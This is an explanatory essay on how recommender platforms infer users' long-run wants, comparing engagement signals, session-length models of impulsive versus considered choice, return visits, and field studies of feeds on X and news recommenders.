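# Inferring what users want in the long run from when they return to a platform

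## What platforms observe and what they infer from it

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each person from far more than anyone could look through. It might pick the next video, order a news feed, or fill the rows of films on a streaming service's home page. To choose well, it has to estimate what the person wants, and it bases that estimate mostly on what the person did before. But people sometimes act on impulse and regret it afterwards, so their past behavior is an unreliable guide to what they want. One proposed remedy is to look beyond the clicks and minutes of a single visit to whether and when the person returns.

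Suppose a user named Hanna opens a video app at 9:30 p.m. and closes it at 11:40. The company's servers log 46 videos started, 31 played to the end, three likes, and one clip sent to a friend. The log could be the same whether she had looked forward to this all day, laughed a good deal and went to bed content, or had meant to watch one clip before phoning her sister and kept going until it was too late to call.

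Hanna's visit, from arrival to departure, is a session, and the activity the company records during it is her engagement. Her utility is how much better off she is, by her own considered judgement, for having used the app. The phone call is her outside option, which is what she would otherwise have done with the time. The company observes the session and her engagement but not her utility, and it usually knows little about her outside option.

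### The loop of logging, predicting and ranking

Meta publishes an account of how Facebook orders the posts in a person's feed, and other large platforms use similar methods. The system first gathers the posts the person could see from friends, groups and followed pages. For each post, it looks up thousands of signals, such as how often the person has commented on videos, how long other people spent on the post, and on how many recent days the person has used Facebook. More than a hundred models use these signals to predict how likely the person is to comment, share or watch a video, and how long they would watch. The system then combines the predictions into one relevance score and sorts the posts by it. It logs what the person does next and uses this as a signal the next time it ranks posts.

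The core of such a score is typically a weighted sum. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms, and the formula they describe looks roughly like this:

score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · P(reply) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that this user will take a particular action on this item, and each weight w sets how much that action counts. A full production system often has hundreds more terms. X's model estimates fifteen kinds of response, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, including replies, reposts and dwell time (how long a person lingers on a post), as well as blocks, mutes and reports.

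Engineers can check the predictions against what users later do, but they can't check the weights this way, because the log doesn't show whether a reply should count as much as four likes or less than one. People also disagree about whether dwell time belongs in the formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* praised an earlier version for apparently leaving dwell time out, arguing that people can't help staring at things they would never choose to share.

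The record also mixes a user's taste with the item's placement, because the system logs responses to its own selections. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models the choices of two million Netflix users among about 7,000 titles and estimates that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it. Randomly varying what people see can help a platform separate the two influences, and Netflix ran such an experiment to check the model. An experiment like this could show what Hanna would have watched under a different ranking, but not whether she would have been glad she watched it.

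### Signals from a second to several months

The signals differ a great deal in how long they take to arrive.

| Signal | Time scale | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | A second or so | The title and picture drew a tap | Whether the item kept its promise |
| Watch time | Seconds to hours | How long the item played | Whether the user cared about it or just let it run |
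| Session length | Minutes to hours | The time from arrival to departure | Whether the user wanted to leave sooner |
| Next-day return | A day | Whether the user opened the app again the next day | Whether a purpose or a habit brought the user back |
| Retention | Weeks to months | The share of users still active after a set period | Which of the many sessions in between made the difference |

Likes, replies and shares fall between the click and the end of the session. They take a little more intent than watching, but a given viewer doesn't like, reply to or share most items; Hanna liked three of 46 videos. Industry writers use "retention" more loosely than the table does, for almost any measure of how many people actively choose to use the platform, such as the number of daily users.

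Fast and slow signals can move in opposite directions. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. They also describe an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed without some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Platforms typically run experiments for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a feature, so a typical test could easily have shown the opposite of the long-run effect.

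*Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay by Tom Cunningham, the first author of the workshop paper, says that company leaders want long-run retention above all and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. *What makes TikTok tick* summarises a New York Times report on an internal TikTok document, which gives more daily users as the company's primary goal and time spent and repeat visits as its main drivers. Engagement still dominates ranking formulas because a click attaches to one item and arrives at once, whereas nobody can observe what a single video did to a person's habits three months later. Companies can only infer such effects, either from many large, slow experiments or from past data in which users who saw different things also differed in other ways. The workshop participants had no agreed method for doing this.

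Platforms can learn something from engagement. Cunningham's essay estimates that a feed ranked by predicted engagement has 1% to 9% more daily users over the long term than one that shows the newest posts first. That range is based largely on what insiders have said, because the experiments Meta made public reported time spent but not daily use. Still, people from several platforms told the workshop that their own long-running experiments had shown the same result.

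### The revealed-preference assumption

To infer what users want from logs of what they do, a platform needs an assumption. It is usually the revealed-preference assumption, that a person's choices show what that person prefers. TikTok's explanation for its users (2023) refers to preferences "as expressed through interactions with the app". *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, points out that a new user's TikTok feed begins with inferences from signals such as how long they watch particular videos. New users do not start by naming friends or accounts to follow.

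*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) breaks the assumption into two premises. The first is that each user has a single utility function, which in effect gives each option a number for the benefit it brings. The second is that users always pick the available option with the highest number. If both premises hold and Hanna let the twentieth video play when she could have phoned her sister, the video was worth more to her than the call. By the same reasoning, each of the 46 videos was worth more to her than the alternatives, so her long evening of watching must have been a good one.

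Platforms have good reasons to infer what users want from their behaviour. Users produce behavioural data without any effort: Facebook ranks feeds for more than two billion people, and each of them generates data just by scrolling. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta researchers, asked people in 18 countries one question about a video they had just seen and collected 63,708 answers between December 2024 and January 2025, which is a lot for a survey but very little compared with behavioural logs. Engagement is also easy to predict, whereas one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of survey answers correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2.

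Behaviour also has the advantage of not depending on what people say about themselves, which can be unreliable. Cunningham's essay reports that users often rate misinformation as "informative" and worth their time. The assumption that behaviour shows what people want is also often right. Someone who watches every video about mending bicycles most likely wants more of them.

### Three ways to model a divided person

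In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give an everyday example in which the assumption that behaviour reveals preference fails. A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps without quite deciding to, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without worrying. The host means well, so the example shows that even a platform with no thought of advertising revenue could misjudge what its users want by reading their behaviour as preference.

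Economists have modelled this kind of conflict in three main ways, which Anwar and colleagues set side by side.

In models of present bias, such as those of David Laibson and of Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, a person gives extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose Hanna counts any later benefit at half its value, and that one more video is worth 5 to her tonight while the sleep she would lose is worth 8 tomorrow. At breakfast both are in the future, so she values the video at 2.5 and the sleep at 4, and prefers the sleep. Late in the evening she values the video at its full 5 and the sleep still at 4, so she prefers the video.

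Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divide the person into a forward-looking self and a myopic one, with the myopic self having more influence over what the person does. Kleinberg and colleagues apply this division to online platforms in a formal model of a user's session. They call the myopic self System 1 and the forward-looking self System 2, using the terms as shorthand rather than as a theory of the brain.

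Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer model a person as a single self choosing among options, each of which has a temptation separate from its worth. Because temptation sways the choice, the person may do better with a shorter menu, and may even pay to keep a tempting option off it.

These families call for somewhat different evidence. If present bias is the problem, researchers should compare what people choose in advance with what they choose on the spot. Anwar and colleagues cite one such study by Katherine Milkman and others, who found that Quickflix customers did not watch rented DVDs in the order they had queued them. If temptation belongs to the options, researchers should compare items and expect some to be more tempting than others, as crisps are more tempting than salad. On any of the three accounts, a log of choices made in the moment gives too much weight to immediate appeal. *Functional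 Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the same criticism of recommenders, arguing that high-volume signals come disproportionately from fast, emotional reactions and that the algorithms learn from those signals.

### Which self counts

Treating a user's considered preferences as the real ones is a value judgement, and none of these models proves it correct. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead say a person simply has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat System 2's as the "actual" ones. Anyone who defines utility by a user's considered judgement makes the same value judgement.

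The best argument for favoring users' considered judgment over their impulses is that many users do so themselves. Anwar and colleagues cite qualitative research in which people regret how they spent their time on content platforms, and in which YouTube users describe long stretches of watching videos they thought mediocre. People also take more into account when they reflect, because they can weigh a video against a phone call or lost sleep, whereas on impulse they respond only to the video.

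The first objection to looking beyond engagement is that doing so is paternalistic. Cunningham's essay reports a view common among hard-headed engineers, that engagement reveals what users prefer and anyone who second-guesses it is imposing their own taste. This objection has more force against a platform that grades content by its own standard of quality than against one that defers to what users think on reflection. But in practice it is the platform that has to find out what users think on reflection. The same essay describes companies testing several wordings of a survey question and choosing among them by how well the answers agree with internal measures of quality and sensitivity. A company that does this could mistake its own opinion for the user's.

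What people want on reflection can also be a poor guide to what they will enjoy on a given evening. One of the three people who wrote *Recommendation and Temptation* ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The wish to see it was presumably sincere, but a service that relied only on such wishes would have kept sending long, worthy films to someone too tired to start them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against assuming that everything that appeals to System 1 leaves the user worse off.

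For a working definition, it still seems better to go by what users endorse on calm reflection, as long as the judgement is their own and leaves room for idle fun. People can look back on a silly evening and be glad of it, as Hanna does in one version of the story. The definition is harder to defend when a user enjoys an hour but regrets it the next morning. It counts that hour as a loss, and readers who think pleasure counts whether or not anyone later approves of it will disagree.

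### Return as evidence

If in-the-moment behaviour overstates impulse, a platform needs a signal from some other moment. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose using return visits. Their intuition is that people keep coming back, in the long run, to a platform that creates utility for them. Engagement that adds no real utility may also bring people back, through what the researchers call moreishness (the pull to consume one more item, whatever its value), but only for a short while. The idea is somewhat plausible because when Hanna decides on Thursday whether to open the app, she is no longer watching Wednesday's videos and has had time to notice what she gave up to watch them.

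However, people also return on impulse, as when they pick up their phones to check for notifications without thinking. Agarwal and colleagues allow for impulsive returns but leave long-term addiction out of their model. Zielnicki and colleagues write that higher retention at Netflix should reflect greater benefit to consumers, but that the size of the benefit depends on the mechanism behind the retention, and they decline to put a precise value on it.

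According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies already tune their feeds to maximise return visits per day, among other things, because advertisers pay for the attention. Agarwal and colleagues instead fit a statistical model to the timing of these visits and try to infer from it how valuable each earlier session was to the user.

The hypothesis to test is that return tracks utility better than engagement does, even if imperfectly. If it holds, Hanna's visits over the following weeks should differ between her two possible evenings, even though that night's log is the same for both. The evening she valued should keep raising the chance of another visit for a long time, while the evening she regretted should raise it only briefly.

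## Why session length cannot separate value from impulse

If the company could tell Hanna's good evening from her bad one using the session itself, it wouldn't need to wait and see whether she came back. The obvious measure is how long she stayed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan built their model of a divided user partly to work out what can be learned from session length. In it, a long session can come from lasting interest or from impulse, and its length alone doesn't show which.

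### The two phases of a session

The user in the model goes through a feed one item at a time. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to System 2, the forward-looking self, for as long as System 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of the outside option, which the user gives up for the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that System 2 wants another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the span of the content.
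- p is the probability that an item appeals to System 1, the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. This is the content's moreishness.

When an item doesn't appeal to System 1, System 2 decides whether to stay, and it leaves if it has had enough. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and does so only if it expects the whole visit, including any part it won't control, to be worth more than the alternative.

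The first phase of the session lasts for as long as System 2 wants more. System 1 may also want more during this phase, but that makes no difference because the user would have stayed anyway. The user always consumes a first item, then a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). The user gains v and gives up W with each item, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

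The second phase begins when System 2 no longer wants to continue. The user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to System 1. If the last item she wanted had no such appeal, she leaves at once. She sees a first unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, for an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items. She gains nothing from them and loses W on each.

Adding the two phases together gives

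expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility here means the benefit beyond the outside option. If the first formula gives a negative number, the user stays away, and both utility and session length are zero.

Unwanted items make the session longer and the user worse off. An item's value, v, doesn't appear in the formula for session length, and affects length only by influencing whether the user comes to the platform.

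### Two sessions of fourteen items

Suppose an item is worth 3 to Hanna while she is interested, the alternative is worth 1, and after each item there is an 80% chance that she wants another. If the content has no pull on System 1, she watches five items on average and gains 10. If p is 0.9, she still wants only five items on average but watches nine more, and her gain falls to 1. The table compares these cases with others, all with v = 3 and W = 1.

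| Moreishness (p) | Span (q) | Expected items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 16 |
| 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 28 |
| 10/11 | 0.8 | 15 | 0 |

Three of the five rows have an average session of fourteen items, and the user's gain in them ranges from 1 to 28. Replacing the content in the first row with that in either the second or the fourth would nearly triple the average session length. One replacement would almost wipe out the user's gain from the visit, while the other would nearly triple it.

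Even the full distribution of session lengths can't show which probability of continuing belongs to which phase. Each phase works like a series of coin tosses, with probability q of continuing in the first phase and p in the second. Session length is one plus the total number of tosses that come up "continue", so swapping p and q leaves the probability of every length unchanged. The second and third rows of the table show such a swap. A platform couldn't tell them apart even with unlimited records of session length, though the user gains 1 in the second row and 16 in the third.

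In the last row, the user breaks even. Any further increase in p makes the visit a loss, so she stops coming, and the expected length drops from fifteen items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if a platform can vary only the moreishness of its content, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. A company that raised p step by step would see one successful experiment after another and then lose the user. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and liken it to people publicly announcing that they are deleting their accounts. Their impression is that these people are often among the heaviest users.

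### The set of content a platform can choose from

Changing content rarely changes p alone, as we have assumed so far. A platform can't set p, q or v directly. It chooses things it can observe, such as topics, video lengths or whether the next clip starts automatically, and each choice determines a combination of the three hidden numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can produce its content manifold. In terms of their party example, some manifolds contain mostly crisps and others mostly salad.

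On some manifolds a little moreishness is good for the user. Suppose that funnier videos appeal more to both selves, so that v rises from 3 to 3 + 0.8p as p goes up, with W = 1 and q = 0.8 as before. At p = 0.5 the average session has six items and the user gains 11, compared with 10 when there is no pull. Raising p further lowers her gain, because the extra fun no longer makes up for the extra unwanted viewing. Sessions keep getting longer, and at p of about 0.93 they average nearly nineteen items and her gain is zero. Longer sessions therefore indicate a larger gain only up to p = 0.5, and session lengths alone don't show where that point is.

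Platforms can also move around the manifold by drawing each item in a feed at random from several sources, which makes the feed's p, q and v weighted averages of theirs. The same averaging can be used to estimate the effect of reminders to take a break. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span, since it rarely satisfies anyone's wish for videos. In the extreme case, a break has no appeal or value and never uses up the user's interest. If such breaks replaced one item in ten in the feed with p = 0.9, the average session would shrink from fourteen items to just under ten, and the user's gain would rise from 1 to about 5. In a feed with no moreishness, the same breaks would only interrupt the user.

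The number of options on the screen matters as well. In a variant of the model, the user picks the next video from several thumbnails, and System 1 takes over if any of them appeals to it. If each of five thumbnails has a 20% chance of appealing to System 1, the chance that at least one does is 67%. But more choice also lets System 2 find something better. A platform that maximises engagement will usually offer more options than is best for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which it offers too few, because a wider choice makes a wary user pickier about staying.

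When the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises utility, they prove that at least one of two things must be true:

1. The engagement-maximising content is more moreish.
2. It has a longer span and a lower value per item.

Suppose the more engaging content isn't more moreish. Then the user's sessions with it must be longer because its span is longer, meaning that System 2 itself wants more items. If the user still gains less from it overall, each item must be worth less to her.

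Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If the alternative is worth 1 per item, five items worth 3 each give a net gain of 10, while ten items worth 1.5 each give a net gain of 5, so the user stays twice as long for half the benefit. She never acts on impulse, because she wants each next video until she has learned what she came for.

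Closing off both possibilities makes engagement a nearly harmless target. If no content has a moreishness above a, and the value of every item lies within b of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2b · T + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the expected session length with the content that is best for her. Take a = 0.1, b = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5. The loss is then at most about 1.3, from a best possible gain of around 10. If moreishness can go as high as 0.9, the bound rises to nearly 29 and guarantees nothing. The result is useful mainly for saying what a platform would have to know before it trusted engagement, and neither condition is something it can check from session lengths. It would need evidence of another kind, such as answers to surveys.

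### How engagement misleads without impulse

The example of the instructional videos suggests that a platform needs to do more than find its moreish content and treat it with suspicion. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies another case in which users have no System 1. At each interaction, a user looks at a set of recommendations and either takes the best one or does something else. Most users prefer popular content, and a minority prefers niche content. The platform doesn't know at first which group a user belongs to, but it can learn from the user's choices.

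Suppose a viewer would get 5 units of value from a chess lesson, 1.2 from football highlights and 1 from putting the phone down. If the app offers him only football, he watches it, and the log records the same success as for a fan who gets 3. Ranking by predicted engagement tends to fill the screen with football, because that is what most people will watch. The platform then has no record of him choosing chess over football, so its data don't reveal the problem. He would have been much happier with the chess lesson, even though he isn't watching football on impulse and won't regret the evening.

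*The Fault in Our Recommendations* proposes showing new users a mixture of popular and niche items and then following their choices. This reduces engagement somewhat, since a slot given to a niche item such as chess is wasted on most people. But Besbes and colleagues show that if a platform values later interactions nearly as much as the present one, the loss is small, and engagement and utility both end up close to the best achievable. A platform that measured only engagement would see the small loss but miss the gain in utility.

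A platform can also deliberately induce heavy use with little benefit, even when its users are fully rational. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2022) model a person who visits a platform for information to help with a decision. In their simplest example, she chooses between two options. The right choice adds 1 to her payoff, the wrong one subtracts 1, and each unit of time spent waiting subtracts 2. If she could choose her own information, she would pick a tip that is right about 73% of the time and arrives fairly soon, for an expected net gain of 0.24. To maximize engagement, the platform instead makes her wait more than three times as long for a tip that is right about 92% of the time. She still waits, because her expected net gain is 0.02 and she would gain nothing by leaving immediately.

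Pushed to its limit, the strategy leaves the user no better off than if she had decided without any information, even though she is free to leave at any moment. Hébert and Zhong assume that the platform knows her preferences perfectly and can shape the flow of information however it likes. When they restrict the kinds of signal it can send, she may keep some of the benefit of the information, and in some circumstances all of it. Real platforms face many such restrictions, so zero benefit is best read as a limiting case. Still, the result shows that long sessions and small gains do not by themselves prove that System 1 is at work.

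### Where the session model is too simple

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple. Several of its assumptions are plainly false of real feeds, so it matters which of them the conclusion depends on.

The most consequential assumption is probably that the user forecasts correctly. She needn't know p, q and v separately, but she must know accurately what a visit is worth to her on average. Nothing else in the model keeps her from making visits that harm her. Suppose that p is really 0.95 and Hanna believes it is 0.8. With the other numbers as before, she expects to gain 6 from each visit but actually loses 9. If she never learns, she keeps coming back and never goes "cold turkey". People presumably learn something from evenings they regret, but the model doesn't describe how, or how fast. A mistaken forecast would also make return visits weaker evidence of what she wants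 in the long run, since she decides whether to return based on that forecast.

The split into two selves seems to matter less, since views and welfare can also diverge under another account of self-control, at least in simulation. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) simulates users with hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias. The feed that ranks posts by how much each user likes them gets the most views, but a different feed, which limits overconsumption, is best for the users. When the bias is extreme, the order of the feed doesn't affect the number of views.

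Items in the model are also independent, so the fortieth video has the same pull as the fourth. In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) fitted an economic model of addiction to two sets of short-video logs, one covering about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers. But they found that users in both datasets responded more strongly to a video the more they had already watched in that session. This build-up lasted an estimated 6.7 minutes on average in one dataset and 4.9 in the other, after which users began to tire. Advertising logs from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, showed almost no build-up.

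Xu and colleagues call the response they measure "utility", but they compute it from predicted clicks and the share of each video that the user watched, so it measures engagement and doesn't show whether anyone was glad to have watched. Watch time appears in that measure and among the variables they use to explain it, which is a reason for some caution about the exact shape of the curve. Still, if the pull does rise and fall within a session, a single p is too crude. Letting p vary would do little to make session length a useful signal, because it would add more unknowns when the record already can't determine two of them.

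Kleinberg and colleagues relax their basic model's assumption that System 2's interest ends all at once. In their variant, each item is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and a forward-looking user responds to greater moreishness by planning to stop sooner. With v = 3, W = 1 and each item worth 80% of the last, expected length rises slowly as p increases, drops from 6.1 items to 5.1 at a p of about 0.53, then rises again. A single experiment could therefore show engagement falling as content became more moreish. Over the whole range, the pattern is much the same as before, with expected length rising from five items at p = 0 to ten at p = 0.9 while the gain falls from 5.1 to 0.7.

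The available content also changes, because creators respond to the ranking. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for engagement. When all users are alike, creators keep adding tricks until users gain nothing from the content. If the content would have had some value without the tricks, users would be better off with random recommendations. With two types of user, either engagement-based or random recommendations can be better for users.

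Because the algorithm also responds to users, they may be able to steer it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) builds on the same two systems but lets System 2 refuse an item and the algorithm learn from the refusal. In one example, a person wants calm music for work but also likes a distracting singer. If she listens to the singer for ten minutes at a time and to calm music for four, she has to turn the singer down more than 60% of the time before switching to calm music serves the algorithm's objective better. Every refusal means giving up a song she would have somewhat enjoyed. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead will find this worthwhile, and the rest end up with recommendations that serve the algorithm's objective.

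In-session data does carry some information about what a user wants, because a refusal is a decision by System 2. But that information comes mostly from patient people. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click with no other use, can greatly reduce how far ahead a user must look. A platform could add such a signal to its design, but it couldn't recover one from logs of how long people stayed.

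The last simplification in the basic model is that users with the same W either all visit or all stay away. Kleinberg and colleagues relax this by letting outside options differ between users, which turns the sudden collapse into a gradual decline. Suppose that W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across the population, with v = 3 and q = 0.8. At p = 0.8, everyone comes and watches nine items on average. At p = 0.9, those who come watch fourteen, but only 57% come. At p = 0.95, they watch twenty-four, but only one person in eight still comes. Averaged over the whole population, the number of items watched per person falls from nine to eight to three, even as the average session gets longer.

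The number of people who visit therefore provides information that the length of their sessions doesn't, which motivates learning from return. Later models go further by letting each user's rate of return change gradually. But the same pressures can affect both whether people come and how long they stay. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a user with little interest in Instagram has a 60% to 65% chance of staying if already in the app and a 30% chance of opening it if not. If the user is more interested, the chances are 90% to 95% and 45%, respectively. When rival apps switch to more addictive content, they become better at keeping people but worse at attracting them. Instagram's best response is to become more addictive too, and the user ends up spending more days on Instagram than before.

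## What field studies find when they compare engagement with satisfaction

Models of a user's session show how engagement could mislead a platform, but not how often or how badly it does so on real services. To find out, researchers need to compare the log with a second measure. Some have asked people about their values, about individual posts or about an article they have just read, while others have compared the films people ordered with the ones they watched first. All of these measures are imperfect proxies for utility, and each is prone to different errors.

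### Stated values and the feed on X

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared what users of X care about with what the platform shows them. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their For You feed, which X's algorithm ranks. Participants also reported their own values using a standard psychological scheme of nineteen values, including caring, tradition and societal security. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

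The main measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The order of a user's own values correlated at 0.30 with how often those values appeared in posts from accounts the user followed, but at −0.15 with how much each value raised a post's chance of appearing in For You. So people followed accounts that broadly matched their values, and the algorithm tended to pick posts from those accounts that matched less well. The algorithm favored posts about tradition and following rules and disfavored posts about caring and dependability.

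The figures differ by party and by the type of action a user takes:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replies to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A replication gave −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans on the first row, so the mismatch seems reliable for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans. Participants barely noticed the mismatch, and both groups thought the algorithm promoted values that slightly matched their own.

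Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded actions, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which people, especially Democrats, reply to posts they object to and the system then shows them more such posts.

The evidence for that loop is thin. The data on participants' own actions consist of 961 events from 149 people, of which about 65 would be replies. The extension recorded them in the 24 hours after it collected the feeds, so these replies can't have shaped the feeds in the study. Another possible explanation for the difference between the parties is that the posts that drew the most engagement from everyone on X fitted Republicans' values better, so Democrats' feeds may reflect other people's likes rather than their own arguments. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism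 still needs a causal test.

Values are also an imperfect measure of satisfaction. A person who values caring most may still want to read about burglaries in her street, but showing her that post would count against the algorithm in the correlation.

### Engagement from interest and engagement from disagreement

Even so, the contrast between reposts and replies suggests a distinction that the session models leave out. People can engage with an item from interest, because they want it or more like it, or from disagreement, because they object to it. In earlier work cited by Epstein and colleagues, Mochon and Schwartz call engagement from disagreement the confrontation effect. A ranking formula that adds up predicted actions treats both kinds of engagement as reasons to show similar posts.

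People who engage with a post because they disagree with it aren't necessarily acting on impulse. Suppose Hanna sees a post with a false claim about vaccines, spends ten minutes writing a careful correction and is glad afterwards that she did. She was using System 2 throughout. Her reply shows that she preferred answering the post to ignoring it once it was on her screen, but not that she was pleased to find it there, let alone that she wants ten more tomorrow. The revealed-preference assumption may hold for her choice to reply, but the platform would still be wrong to infer from that choice that she wants to see more posts like it.

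Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the X study, reports that people engage more with posts they object to than with posts they agree with. The study itself found the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up more than nine in ten of the recorded actions. Only replies departed from this pattern, and among Republicans even replies leaned very slightly towards posts that matched their values.

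If replies are the problem, a platform can change how it counts them without giving up on engagement. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing posts that enraged them. He said that the company had recently multiplied the weight of the reply prediction by fifteen for posts by friends, and that this had cut such posts roughly tenfold. Data from 2024 can't test his account, but the idea behind the change is sensible, since a reply to a friend is more likely to come from interest than a reply to a stranger.

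### Asking about each post

A list of someone's values may be a poor guide to what they want from a social network. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about individual tweets instead. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States through a site for paid online tasks. For each user they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one and how it made them feel.

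Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread). For political tweets, however, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

A company that looked only at activity would have judged Twitter's engagement-based feed a clear success, although users reported a slight improvement overall and a worse choice of political tweets. Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with this feed than with the chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023, and the algorithmic feed again raised engagement.

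Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test their rankings for retention and that people return to places that make them feel good. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. This is some evidence against the idea that optimizing for return visits will by itself remove what upsets people, although the researchers did not observe whether anyone came back.

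The researchers also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. People can want partisan material even on reflection, so a feed that matched their considered preferences wouldn't necessarily be good for politics.

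The study covers only ten tweets per feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Answering the same questions about some twenty tweets may also have tired them. A more basic limitation is that the study compares two feeds without recording which tweets each person would have clicked or replied to. It can show that the algorithm chose political tweets people didn't want, but not what those people would have done to encourage that choice.

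### Articles people want and articles they wish they wanted

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender for immediate wants and another for aspirations, and randomly assigned people to one of them. To train the recommenders, they showed 898 people posts of news articles and asked how much they "actually" wanted to read each one and how much they would "ideally" want to. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now and how likely they were to save it for later. The recommenders used these answers to predict which of ten other articles each person would actually, or ideally, most want to read.

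Each participant received the actual pick, the ideal pick or a random article. Participants could say whether they wanted to read it, but all of them had to, so the ratings include people whom the headline hadn't attracted. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal picks differed.

| Outcome | Actual pick | Ideal pick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
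| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring utility as a user's own judgement of being better off. The recommender for actual wants was more likely to suggest an article about a paternity scandal, while the one for ideals was more likely to suggest personal finance tips. Fewer people chose the ideal picks, but those picks scored clearly higher on this measure of utility. People enjoyed the actual picks more, as their choices had suggested they would, so anyone who values pleasure for its own sake could reasonably prefer those.

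The row about using the service again matters most for the proposal to learn from return. The ideal pick scores higher there, as the proposal requires, but only by 0.18 of a point, about a quarter of the gap in feeling better off. People may not act on intentions they form after one article in a paid study, and those who did come back would have many other reasons to. If real visits follow the same pattern as these answers, return contains some information about utility, but a platform would need very many visits to detect it.

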